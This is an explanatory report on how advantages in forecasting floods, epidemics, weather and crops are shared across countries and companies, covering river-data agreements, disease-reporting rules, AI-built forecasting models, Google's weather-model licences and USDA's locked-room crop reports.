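Suppose a flood is moving at 7 km an hour towards a city, and the gauge that detects it is 350 km upstream in another country. If the reading arrives at once, the city has 50 hours' warning. If readings arrive only twice a day, it may lose up to 12 of those hours. If the upstream country sends nothing, the city has to rely on a gauge at the border, 70 km away, which gives it only 10 hours.

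India depends on China for such readings on the Brahmaputra, which rises in Tibet as the Yarlung Tsangpo. Under a memorandum first signed in 2002, China sent data from three Tibetan stations twice a day during the flood season. A 2014 plan set India's annual fee at 850,000 yuan, roughly $125,000, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. India also agreed in the plan to tell China how it uses the data in flood forecasting, according to the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

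India did not receive China's hydrological data in 2017. Sharing should have begun on 15 May, but in August an Indian foreign ministry spokesman said that nothing had arrived, IANS's *China has not shared hydrological data this year* reported. Indian and Chinese troops were then in a standoff of more than ten weeks on the Doklam plateau, on the disputed border between China and Bhutan. The spokesman declined to link the missing data to the standoff, according to ANI's *China didn't share hydrological data on Brahmaputra*. Floods in the Indian state of Assam killed more than 160 people that year, Deccan Herald reported.

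China said floods had washed away the measuring sites, according to NDTV. That can happen in such terrain, but a Bangladeshi minister told the BBC in September 2017 that his country was still receiving Chinese data on the same river. The border dispute therefore looks like at least part of the reason. It is much harder to say how many lives the data would have saved. Much of the Brahmaputra's monsoon water enters the river below the three stations, so readings from Tibet improve an Indian forecast but are not enough to produce one.

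China resumed sharing in 2018, but the memorandum had to be renewed every five years and expired on 5 June 2023, according to The Wire. Indian officials say they have received no Brahmaputra data since that month, as Nyidon reports in *India seeks river data from China as mega-dam construction advances*. On 6 August 2026, while Assam was flooded again, India asked for an early meeting of the two countries' river experts, according to The Week's *Amid warming ties, India pushes China for transborder rivers, hydro projects meet* (2026). On 25 August, according to Xinhua's *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point consensus* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold the meeting in September and to keep discussing data and the renewal of the memorandums, but they set no date for the data to resume.

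The data will soon matter more because China is building a hydropower dam on the lower Yarlung Tsangpo that Nyidon expects to be the world's largest, at a cost of about 1.2 trillion yuan. India can estimate rain over Tibet from satellites and weather models, but it can't use them to tell when an operator will open the dam's gates.

China has been more generous to Nepal. On 26 August 2026, a glacier collapse in Nepal sent a mudslide into Gyirong Port, on the Chinese side of the border. A week later, 21 people were confirmed dead and 541 missing. China was sending Nepal daily updates on glacial lakes and on a lake dammed by debris, according to Xinhua's *China to continue hydrological information sharing with Nepal to support disaster response* (2026). The claims about how much the updates helped come from the ministry that sent them. The ministry wants a permanent agreement with Nepal on river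 data, which would make the data more dependable for Nepal before the next disaster.

### India's flood alerts to Pakistan

India is downstream of China but upstream of Pakistan. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives India the use of three eastern rivers and gives Pakistan the use of three western ones, on which India has limited rights. It also requires each country to tell the other about "extraordinary discharges" and flood flows that may affect it, according to AquaPedia's *Indus Waters Treaty*.

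Routine river readings under the treaty may arrive as late as three months after the measurement, too late to warn of a flood. India therefore sent flood data from 1 July to 10 October under a separate arrangement, reviewed every year, which its Ministry of Water Resources called "a gesture of goodwill". In 2019 India let the arrangement lapse, and at one point was sending readings from a single site once a day, as Asif reports in *India keeps silence on water accord renewal* (2019). Pakistan thus had a treaty right to be told of an extraordinary flood, but depended on India's goodwill for the daily readings it needed to see one building up.

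After gunmen killed 26 people in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, in April 2025, India declared the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up support for cross-border terrorism. When floods came that summer, India still sent alerts, but it sent them on humanitarian grounds and through diplomats instead of the commission set up by the treaty. *Implementing the Indus Water Treaty's Data-Exchange Regime*, from the Pakistani research institute ISSRA, argues that this change of channel appears to break the treaty. The diplomatic route also reduces lead time, because each extra office adds delay and an embassy can only forward questions about readings that the commission's engineers could ask each other directly.

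The weakness of this arrangement showed in July 2026, when the Chenab rose. Iqbal reported in *India releases water into Chenab river as flood risk rises in Pakistan* (2026) that India had released water without telling Pakistan. According to IANS's *Baseless and technically untenable* (2026), India replied that heavy rain had caused the rise and that the flow had never reached the level that calls for a special warning. India also cited a 22 July advisory in which Pakistan's own flood forecasters blamed the rain. The advisory supports India on the main cause of the flood, but it does not rule out that a release added to it. Shared hourly readings from the dams could have shown whether one did.

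On 31 August 2026, a court of arbitration in The Hague ruled unanimously that the Indus Waters Treaty remains fully in force. The court held that no rule lets a state suspend a treaty because it is sovereign, and that even sponsorship of terrorism, if proved, would not be a material breach of an agreement about water. It also rejected the argument that the suspension was a lawful countermeasure, partly because the suspension would impair India's human rights obligations, according to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026). Pakistan welcomed the decision, as Ahmed and Saaliq report in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (2026). India rejected it the same day. It has never recognised the court and maintains that the treaty is still in abeyance, according to News On AIR's *New Delhi rejects Court of Arbitration award on Indus Water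 Treaty* (2026). In practice, India still decides what it sends to Pakistan.

### Early warnings for everyone by 2027

A right to be warned also does little for people whose country cannot pass warnings on to them. In March 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a goal of protecting everyone on Earth with early warning systems by the end of 2027. The programme, Early Warnings for All, covers understanding local risks, observing and forecasting hazards, delivering warnings, and preparing people to act on them.

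In the UN's 2025 count, 119 countries, about 60 per cent of the total, reported having a warning system for several kinds of hazard, up from 56 in 2015. That is an average gain of about six countries a year, and about 80 countries had still not reported one. Meeting the 2027 target would require progress many times faster. The count also relies on governments' own reports, and a country can have a system whose warnings never reach its remote villages.

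States and companies offer ready-made systems that could speed this up. In July 2025 the China Meteorological Administration launched MAZU, which combines Chinese satellite data and AI forecasts with software for issuing warnings. China offers it to developing countries, and it builds on cloud-based systems that China had made for countries such as Pakistan and Ethiopia. A weather service can get a working system this way within months. But if the software and forecasts run on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change or withdraw them, and may also learn a good deal about the country's weak points.

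Google's Flood Hub, a free website, forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in more than 100 countries. Its model learned how rain turns into flow from rivers with gauges, and applies this to rivers without them. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as the same-day estimates of the leading public global system. This makes downstream countries less dependent on their upstream neighbours, because the model can predict a rain-fed flood without the upstream state's consent. The same is not true of floods caused by a sudden dam release or a collapsing glacier, which are the ones the upstream state knows most about.

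A free warning service that fails unnoticed may be worse than one the company shuts down. Google's phone-based alert system badly underestimated an earthquake that struck Turkey in February 2023. Google told the BBC in 2025 that it had sent its most urgent alert to 469 people, although about 10 million were close enough to have received one. It had earlier said the system had performed well. A government that relies on a foreign supplier therefore needs the record of every alert and enough gauges of its own to check the forecasts.

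India depends on Bhutan for some of its flood data, but it helps pay for the stations that collect it. Bhutan maintains 36 stations on rivers that flow into India, and India pays for 27 of them and uses readings from all of them in its flood forecasts, according to the Parliament of India. Experts from both countries had met 39 times by October 2025 to review the network. Bhutan would lose money by closing it. The two governments are on good terms, though, so nobody knows how the network would fare in a serious quarrel.

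### Which arrangements survived a quarrel

India and Pakistan provide the best comparison, because the same two governments share different kinds of warnings through different channels. India's weather service is the WMO's regional centre for cyclones in the northern Indian Ocean and sends its advisories to Pakistan and about a dozen other countries. In June 2023, after years of very poor relations between the two countries, Cyclone Biparjoy approached the coast near their border, and each evacuated tens of thousands of people. India also sends Pakistan river data that go to no other country. It reduced these data in 2019, and the regular channel for sending them closed in 2025.

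India could not deny Pakistan a cyclone advisory without disrupting a service that many other countries rely on, and Pakistan could still look at other centres' forecasts. Tsunami warnings have a similar safeguard, because three centres cover the whole ocean. A flood reading goes from one sender to one recipient, so withholding it is easy and hurts only the country the sender is angry with.

The nuclear-test network has also held up. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023 but said it would keep its monitoring stations running. It had good reason to, since it receives the other members' data in return. China, by contrast, gets no comparable forecast from India, because the rivers flow from China to India, and the fee is tiny for a government that can afford the Yarlung Tsangpo dam. Their agreement also expires every five years, and each time China can stop sharing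 data without breaking a promise.

India kept sending Pakistan its most urgent flood alerts after renouncing the treaty. Sending an alert takes almost no effort, and India would have drawn heavy blame if it had stayed silent before a deadly flood. The threat of blame is less effective for routine readings, because nobody can identify the people killed by one missing measurement. India has another reason to resume sharing those readings, because each summer it asks China for the same kind of data, and China can point out that India withholds it from Pakistan.

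## Epidemics, where the forecaster depends on those who may suffer from the forecast

A country that reports a new disease can lose flights and tourists within a day, whereas India gives up almost nothing when it tells Pakistan that a river is rising. On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the World Health Organization (WHO) about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which the WHO soon named Omicron. The next day, the United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five nearby countries.

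An epidemic forecaster needs patients to see a doctor, laboratories to test them and hospitals to report the results, whereas a weather forecaster can use satellites to measure the air over a country without that country's help. From May to October 2024, the federal government did not require American hospitals to report COVID-19 admissions, and many stopped. Patients may also have reasons to keep their illness private. Weekly totals for a large city conceal who is ill, but a single case reported in a village may identify the patient.

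People can also change the course of an epidemic after reading a forecast of it. Suppose weekly hospital admissions are at 1,000 and growing by a fifth each week, so the forecast for four weeks later is 2,074. If the forecast persuades people to cut their contacts by a quarter, admissions may instead shrink by a tenth each week, to 656. The forecast would be about three times the actual number, but it may have kept many people out of hospital.

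### How forecasters predict an epidemic

Some epidemic models divide a population into people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who are immune, and calculate how many move from one group to the next. Others project recent numbers forward using the pattern of past seasons, or use machine learning to find such patterns. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) examined 28 models, only 7 of which explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

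Every model starts from incomplete data about the present. American figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness arrive one to two weeks late, and hospitals keep correcting their admission figures after that. Most forecasts therefore cover only the next one to four weeks. In the COVID-19 forecasts that Cramer's team studied, the error was about 76 per cent larger at four weeks ahead than at one.

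Forecasters usually give a range of possible numbers for each state and week. The standard measure of their error is the weighted interval score (WIS), which is lower for better forecasts and works much like the CRPS for weather ensembles.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where research groups, companies and individuals could submit forecasts every week. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from more than 90 teams, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The organisers combined each week's forecasts into one, which the CDC published.

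Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of COVID-19 deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared them with a simple baseline in which each coming week has as many deaths as the last one.

| Forecast | Error relative to the baseline | How often the 95% range contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes, the best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
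| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

The combined forecast had 39 per cent less error than the baseline but only about 3 per cent less than the best single model. Its main advantage was that nobody had to choose a single model in advance. Nobody could have known in April 2020 which one to trust, and the ranking changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next. The combined forecast was rarely the best for a given state and week, but it was in the top half more than 75 per cent of the time, and it was the only model that beat the baseline in every location.

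Extra data did not guarantee a better forecast. Three of the seven best single models used only the public counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. A company therefore cannot rely on extra data, such as phone locations, to give it an advantage.

The forecasts were least reliable when hospitals needed them most. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in Florida and North Dakota, the combined forecast's 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome less than 80 per cent of the time.

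Combining forecasts helps because some of their errors cancel out. If n models are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, then

error variance of the average ÷ error variance of one model = r + (1 − r)/n

Averaging ten models removes 72 per cent of the error variance if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but only 18 per cent if it is 0.8. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) therefore recommends building models that err in different ways. A slightly worse model with different errors can improve the combined forecast more than another copy of the best model.

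*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* similarly found that no type of model was consistently the most accurate, but the CDC's combined forecast was among the best every year. Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate. Europe has had its own forecasting hub since 2023, covering flu-like illness and other respiratory infections in 26 countries, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026).

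### Google Flu Trends

Years before the COVID-19 hub, Google tried to track flu faster than the CDC, using data that only Google had. In November 2008 it launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Its researchers had compared the 50 million most common search queries with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that matched best. Google Flu Trends estimated current illness rather than forecasting it. But its estimates appeared after about a day, while the CDC's figures took one to two weeks, so Google seemed to have a lead of a week or more.

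*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates of flu-like illness with medical records. The estimates explained 91 per cent of the national variation on the data Google had used to build the model, but 64 per cent in later use. For New York, the figure fell from 89 to 3 per cent.

The main reason was the H1N1 flu pandemic, which reached the United States in the spring of 2009. The model had learned what people search for during winter flu, and it registered only about 3 per cent of the extra illness in the pandemic's first wave. At the peak in New York City, 14.3 per cent of emergency visits were for flu-like illness, while Google's estimate for New York was 1.4 per cent.

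Google rebuilt the model that autumn, and this time its estimates were too high. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, its estimate of flu-like illness was 10.6 per cent of doctor visits, while the CDC's was 6.1 per cent. The model had been too high most of the time since August 2011, but the errors attracted little attention until early 2013. CDC figures from three weeks earlier would have given a better estimate of current flu levels.

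A hospital that had relied on Google's estimates alone would have prepared for nearly twice as much flu as it got in the worst week of that winter. Anyone could compare the estimates with the CDC's, but outsiders could not find out why Google's were wrong. Google never published the 45 search terms it used, and it kept changing its search engine. For example, it had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which may have increased flu searches even when flu had not increased. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of new ways to track outbreaks.

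The searches were still useful as a supplement. Adding them to older CDC data would have cut the error by about a quarter. Researchers now use them this way. In *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026) combine Google search trends with official figures to predict when outbreaks will begin.

### Forecasting models written by AI

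Google's next attempt used public data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes a forecasting program. The system runs the program on past data and scores it. It then picks one of the programs written so far, usually a high-scoring one but sometimes one it has hardly explored, and the language model tries to improve it. Scores stop rising after 300 to 1,000 attempts.

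Many of the system's ideas came from the Hub. The researchers gave the system short descriptions of other teams' models and asked it to combine them in pairs. In a three-week test on COVID-19 hospital admissions, 14 of the system's strategies beat the Hub's combined forecast, and ten of those combined two teams' models. The researchers also forecast the whole 2024–25 season after it ended and reported an average WIS of 26, against 29 for the Hub.

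*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) used data provided by Google's researchers to show that the full-season comparison was unfair. The Hub's teams had to use the figures available each week, while Google's programs used figures that hospitals had since corrected. Suppose hospitals in one state report 60 admissions for Christmas week and later raise the number to 100. A team that sees 60 may wrongly predict a decline, while a team that sees 100 can avoid that mistake.

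Google's error was 31 per cent lower than the Hub's where later corrections had changed the latest figure by more than a quarter, but the two were equal where the change was 1 per cent or less. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of Google's apparent lead. The AI-written models would probably have done about as well as the Hub that season. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that another AI model outranked the CDC's combined flu forecast in two past seasons, but those rankings also come from corrected data.

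Google then entered the CDC's live forecasting hubs for the 2025–26 season, where nobody could see corrected figures in advance. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that an average of Google's AI-written models consistently matched or beat the hubs' combined forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, a virus most dangerous to infants and old people. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) add in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy of the season for all three diseases. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier study, accept this result.

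Nicholas Reich runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. He is also a consultant on Google's project, according to Google Research (2026), and he co-wrote the paper on the live season. These overlapping roles are less of a concern than they might be, because the scores follow a fixed formula and the teams submit their forecasts before the outcome is known.

### Whether one actor can lead

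One company can beat the combined forecasts of dozens of teams, at least for American hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead. It is less certain that the company can stay ahead, because the evidence covers one season and Bracher and Funk note that models' relative performance can vary a lot over time.

Google also has few secrets to protect its lead. It uses the same hospital figures as everyone else and has published its method, which works with other companies' language models too. When Aygün and colleagues had several models write flu forecasting programs, the lowest error score was 72.7 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 74.6 with OpenAI's GPT-5. A university with access to a good commercial model could probably build something similar. Exclusive data might protect a lead better, but the Hub's record suggests that such data are hard to use well.

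A bigger worry is that other teams will stop forecasting. If health agencies stop funding them because Google is ahead, the combined forecast will lose the variety that makes it reliable, and Google's system will have fewer new ideas to combine. A new team would need years to gain the experience of one that quit. For now, Google takes part in the shared system, and the charts of flu admissions in CDC (2026) show Google's forecasts next to those of universities.

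### What a country must report

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are a binding agreement on disease outbreaks that covers nearly every country. A government must assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours. It then has 24 hours to notify the WHO if the outbreak could become an international emergency. To decide this, officials ask whether the outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must report the outbreak. It must then keep sending laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths.

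The fourth question shows that the drafters knew reporting could harm the country that reports. The IHR therefore require countries to have scientific reasons for travel bans and to use milder measures if those would work as well. A country that refuses entry to travellers must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot punish it.

Governments amended the IHR in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them. The amendments created a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". They also strengthened the detection of threats and improved access to money and medical supplies, according to *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) by the Independent Panel, a group of senior figures who reviewed the response to COVID-19. The amendments did not add stronger penalties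 for unjustified travel bans.

### Indonesia's flu samples

A country can warn others about a disease with a report, but laboratories need samples of the virus to make a vaccine. For decades countries sent flu samples to a WHO laboratory network, which passed suitable viruses on to manufacturers without asking for anything in return. By early 2007 H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. When Indonesia learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, it stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesians would probably be unable to afford the vaccine.

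Refusing to share samples was dangerous for everyone, including Indonesians, because the WHO's laboratories could no longer follow how the virus was changing in Indonesia. But the complaint was fair, because rich countries had already reserved much of the world's capacity to make pandemic vaccines, and Indonesia had nothing else to bargain with.

In 2011 the WHO's members answered with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that use the WHO network together pay about $28 million a year towards preparedness. A vaccine maker that receives samples must also sign a contract, with options such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine or reserving that much for the WHO at an affordable price. Because companies sign before a pandemic, the WHO does not have to bargain for vaccine during one.

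The framework has two large gaps. It covers only flu, and its contracts apply only to companies that receive physical samples. A company can now download a virus's genetic sequence and design a vaccine without handling the virus.

### The price of reporting Omicron

South Africa had no such framework when it reported Omicron. Its scientists, and others in Botswana, found the variant because they regularly sequenced virus samples. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Researchers there warned that the loss of flights could delay the chemicals they needed for more sequencing, so the bans threatened the supply of data that other countries wanted.

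Dutch officials soon found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported the variant. It was already in Europe, which greatly weakened the case for bans aimed at one region. An early ban can still delay an outbreak by days or weeks and give hospitals time to prepare. But this helps the country that imposes the ban, while the country that reported the variant suffers most of the harm. A government that had never looked for new variants would have had nothing to report, and might have kept its tourism for a few more weeks.

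### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. The members left the most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted that annex.

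The basic exchange resembles the flu framework. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and medicines they produce against the disease, with at least 10 per cent as a donation.

Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2026, so the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from July by the Africa Group and the European Union. Both include binding contracts, recognised databases for genetic sequences, and a laboratory network that the WHO would coordinate. They differ on where to keep the samples and data, the conditions for passing them on, and when a user begins to owe something in return.

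When the duty begins largely determines how much a country would receive. If it began when a company downloaded a sequence, it would cover nearly everyone who benefits, but the databases would have to track their users. If it began only when a company sold a product, scientists could download the data more freely, but by then the company would have less reason to agree to generous terms. More than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025, and negotiators still disagree on whether the annex should include finished contracts or only minimum requirements.

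Progress since then has been slow. In September the negotiators discussed which pathogens the annex should cover but had not decided whether to exclude flu viruses (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). At the end of that round, members reaffirmed that they would finish the annex for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). An earlier special session is possible, but Buder reports that people close to the talks think it unlikely.

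### What the suppliers of data should receive

None of these rules requires anyone to share a forecast of how a disease will spread. The IHR cover events that have already occurred. The WHO may consider information from unofficial sources, which could include a forecast, but a company with a forecast does not have to send it. Weather services get better terms under the WMO's data policy.

| Rules | What countries share | What they receive | A right to forecasts? |
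|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Reports of outbreaks, case numbers, laboratory results | Advice and help, weak protection from travel bans | No |
| Flu framework of 2011 | Samples of possible pandemic flu viruses | Some vaccine, money for preparedness | No |
| Pandemic Agreement, once in force | Samples and genetic sequences | Some vaccines, tests and medicines | No |
| WMO data policy | Core weather observations | Global weather forecasts | Yes |

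The cheapest thing a company can give a country in return for its case numbers is the epidemic forecast made from them. Sending the forecast to the country's health ministry costs almost nothing, and the ministry can check it against what happens. But a forecast would not have satisfied Indonesia, which already knew that bird flu was dangerous and wanted a vaccine.

Vaccines do not make up for a travel ban. Suppose a country that finds a new virus would gain $50 million from the outside help that follows a prompt report, but faces a 60 per cent chance of travel bans that would cost it $200 million. Its expected loss from the bans is $120 million, so reporting would leave it $70 million worse off on average. If the early warning is worth $2 billion to other countries, they could easily pay the country enough to make reporting worthwhile. They would have to promise the money beforehand, because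 once the country reports the virus, they already have the information they need. The payment should also depend on laboratory confirmation, or governments could profit from false alarms.

AI forecasters make this problem more urgent because they may draw attention to a country before its own officials do. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an AI disease-warning system tested on official Chinese and American data. In one case, its forecasts rose before the official notice of an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection that people usually catch from contaminated food. This is only one example, but earlier warnings could spare many people an illness. However, if such forecasts lead to bans on countries that publish detailed case numbers but not on those that publish nothing, governments will have a reason to publish less, and the forecasts will get worse.

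Payments to a government may also fail to reach the people who produce the data. A nurse who fills in a form for every patient gains nothing from a vaccine contract, and a clinic without test kits cannot report a new virus, whatever the reward. Some of the money should therefore pay for laboratories and staff for as long as they send usable data, as SOFF does for weather stations. Patients also need to know that nobody will use their records to identify them, since those who fear being identified may avoid the clinic and be missing from the data.

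## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

A holder sharing an advantage can release raw data, model weights, the live forecast, a forecast for official agencies only, or a public warning. Each helps different people. A mayor who receives the weights of a flood model cannot tell whether the river will rise without a computer, fresh data and somebody who can read the output. A warning lets her act at once, but she cannot check it.

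| Form of release | Who can use it | What it costs the holder | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Forecasters with a model of their own | The whole lead, if it rests on the data | Readings may expose patients or customers |
| Model weights | Anyone with a computer, fresh input data and skilled staff | Rivals can copy and improve the model | The model ages, and nobody can recall a bad copy |
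| Live forecast for everyone | Companies, traders, weather services, the public | Lost sales, running costs | It may contradict the official warning, or stop |
| Forecast for agencies only | Official forecasters | Running costs and support | The agency may ignore it or sit on it |
| Public warning | Everyone it reaches | Legal risk and reputation | False alarms, confusion over whom to believe |

### What Google releases and what it keeps

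For cyclones, Google shares model weights and live forecasts but leaves public warnings to official agencies. The weights it released on 6 August 2026 have the most generous terms. The code is under Apache 2.0 and the weights are under CC BY 4.0. Both licences allow commercial use, and Google cannot revoke them for anyone who follows their terms, which mainly require giving credit. A hedge fund may therefore retrain the model and trade on its forecasts, and a weather service may base official forecasts on it, a use that Google DeepMind expressly invites.

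Canada's weather service has already built on an older Google model, GraphCast. According to ECCC's *Experimental Global Environmental eMuLator (GDPS-GEML) data in GRIB2 format*, the weather service trained its own version on ERA5 and more recent analyses. It runs this version twice a day and publishes the new weights.

Google's list of open models includes WeatherNext 2, the cyclone model and two older ones, but not WeatherNext 3, which the company announced four weeks after the August release. The open WeatherNext 2 weights were trained on data up to 2024, according to a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They start from ECMWF's operational analysis, so anyone who runs them still depends on ECMWF every day. The open models cannot produce WeatherNext 3's hourly updates, so an airport watching for thunderstorms would need Google's live service.

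Anyone can see forecasts based on WeatherNext 3 in Google Search, and Google offers them to app developers through its Weather API. Only users Google has approved can get the full data, with 64 scenarios. Anyone may republish a forecast under CC BY 4.0 starting one hour after the time it describes. A forecast for noon on Friday can therefore be republished from 1 p.m. that day, when it is useful for checking Google's record but too late to help people prepare for the weather.

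Stricter terms apply until then. Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025), written when the free licence began only after 48 hours, let a company use the live forecasts internally and build products on them. With few exceptions, the company may not pass on the raw data, and recolouring a map or cutting out one region does not count as building a product. The terms also exclude residents of several countries. Some of these countries, such as Iran and North Korea, are under American sanctions, but the list also includes Japan, South Korea and Indonesia. Google gives no reason, though national law may be one, since Japan requires private forecasters to hold a licence.

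Google may end the live service at its sole discretion and promises only to try to give reasonable notice. It caps its total liability at $500. Users who publish findings must add that the data are "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use".

The National Hurricane Center nevertheless uses Google's forecasts for real storms, and it has a separate research agreement with the company. Google sends its cyclone forecasts in near real time, and NOAA supplies data and evaluates each new model. This means some of the world's most experienced hurricane forecasters test Google's models. A small weather service has less to offer Google and may have to accept its standard terms.

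Open weights protect such a service better than the live feed does, because Indonesia's forecasters may run them and Google cannot take them back. A service could use the live forecasts while they are available and keep the open model ready as a backup. Another alternative is ECMWF, which releases its AI forecasts free as soon as the model produces them and lets anyone redistribute or sell them.

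Even the same model can come with different terms. Google lets people who download the weights of WeatherNext 2 use them to develop a competing product, but it forbids this for customers who rent the model on its cloud.

### The crop reports and the two-second lead

When people trade on a forecast, it matters who receives it first. In the early 1900s, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published its cotton estimates at noon, but one of its statisticians gave a New York trader the figures beforehand. Bernard recounts in *Under Lock And Key* that the department responded to rumours of leaks by keeping its staff inside until publication. The leak continued because a raised window blind could signal the figure to someone outside. In June 1905 the figure changed after the signal, and the trader complained that the official report was fraudulent. A month later, Agriculture Secretary Wilson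 called the accused statistician, Edwin Holmes, a "scoundrel" in *Letter from James Wilson to Theodore Roosevelt* (1905).

A board took over the estimates that year. *American Crop Reports*, a newspaper article from 1920, describes its members working in a locked room with guards at the doors. USDA's statistical agency, NASS, still works this way, according to its *Questions and Answers about Statistical Reporting Procedures*. Field offices send in encrypted estimates. Before anyone decrypts them, an officer guards the only entrance, and staff seal the window shades and switch off the telephones and the internet. Nobody may leave until the report is out. Even the Secretary of Agriculture sees the report only after entering the room to sign it. NASS announces the date and hour of each release in advance, so people would notice if officials held back an awkward figure.

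By 2018, six news services were receiving USDA's reports 90 minutes before publication and writing their stories inside the locked area. At noon they sent the stories out over fast fibre-optic lines, while USDA's website took about two seconds to post the same figures. USDA (2018) cited evidence of trades worth millions of dollars in those two seconds and ended the reporters' early access from 1 August.

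Bloomberg's *Flash Boys on the Farm Arms Race Gets Unleashed Over Crop Data* objected that the firm whose program read the website first would now have a head start. Bloomberg had just lost its early access, but the objection is sound, because a website cannot serve every reader in the same microsecond. Suspending trading would do more to remove the head start, since a two-second lead is worth nothing if the market stays closed for ten minutes. In 1905 the markets paused trading for an hour from noon on report days, but that could not stop a trader who knew the figure in the morning from acting on it before noon.

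A storm forecast needs different timing, because holding it back until a fixed hour could lead to deaths, and nobody in the storm's path loses if a neighbour hears the warning ten minutes earlier. Officials may reasonably see it first so that they can check it and prepare advice, provided they do not trade on it.

### Relying on one public forecast

When everyone receives the same report, its errors reach everyone too. On 23 October 2026, USDA corrected its September corn estimates because an error in its acreage weights had affected the yields for Kansas and Nebraska, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *After Rare USDA Correction, Corn Growers Question Crop Data Reliability* (2026). USDA left its October projection of 181.2 bushels an acre unchanged, but growers, grain dealers and traders had been using the same incorrect September estimates for several weeks.

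In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that even an honest public forecast can make people's decisions worse. In their model, people want to judge the world correctly but also want to act like everyone else, as traders often do. Each person has a private estimate, and all of them see one public forecast. Because everyone knows that the others see it too, they give it too much weight:

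weight on the public forecast = α ÷ (α + (1 − r)β)

Here α is the precision of the public forecast and β is the precision of a private estimate, where precision means one divided by the error variance. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching others. If r is 0, they weigh the forecast and the estimate correctly.

If r is 0.75 and the public forecast has ten times the error variance of a private estimate, people give the public forecast a weight of 29 per cent, when the correct weight is 9 per cent. The average squared error of their decisions is then a third higher than if nobody had published a forecast. If the public forecast is instead as precise as a private estimate, people still give it too much weight, 80 per cent instead of 50, but publishing it reduces their average squared error by about a third.

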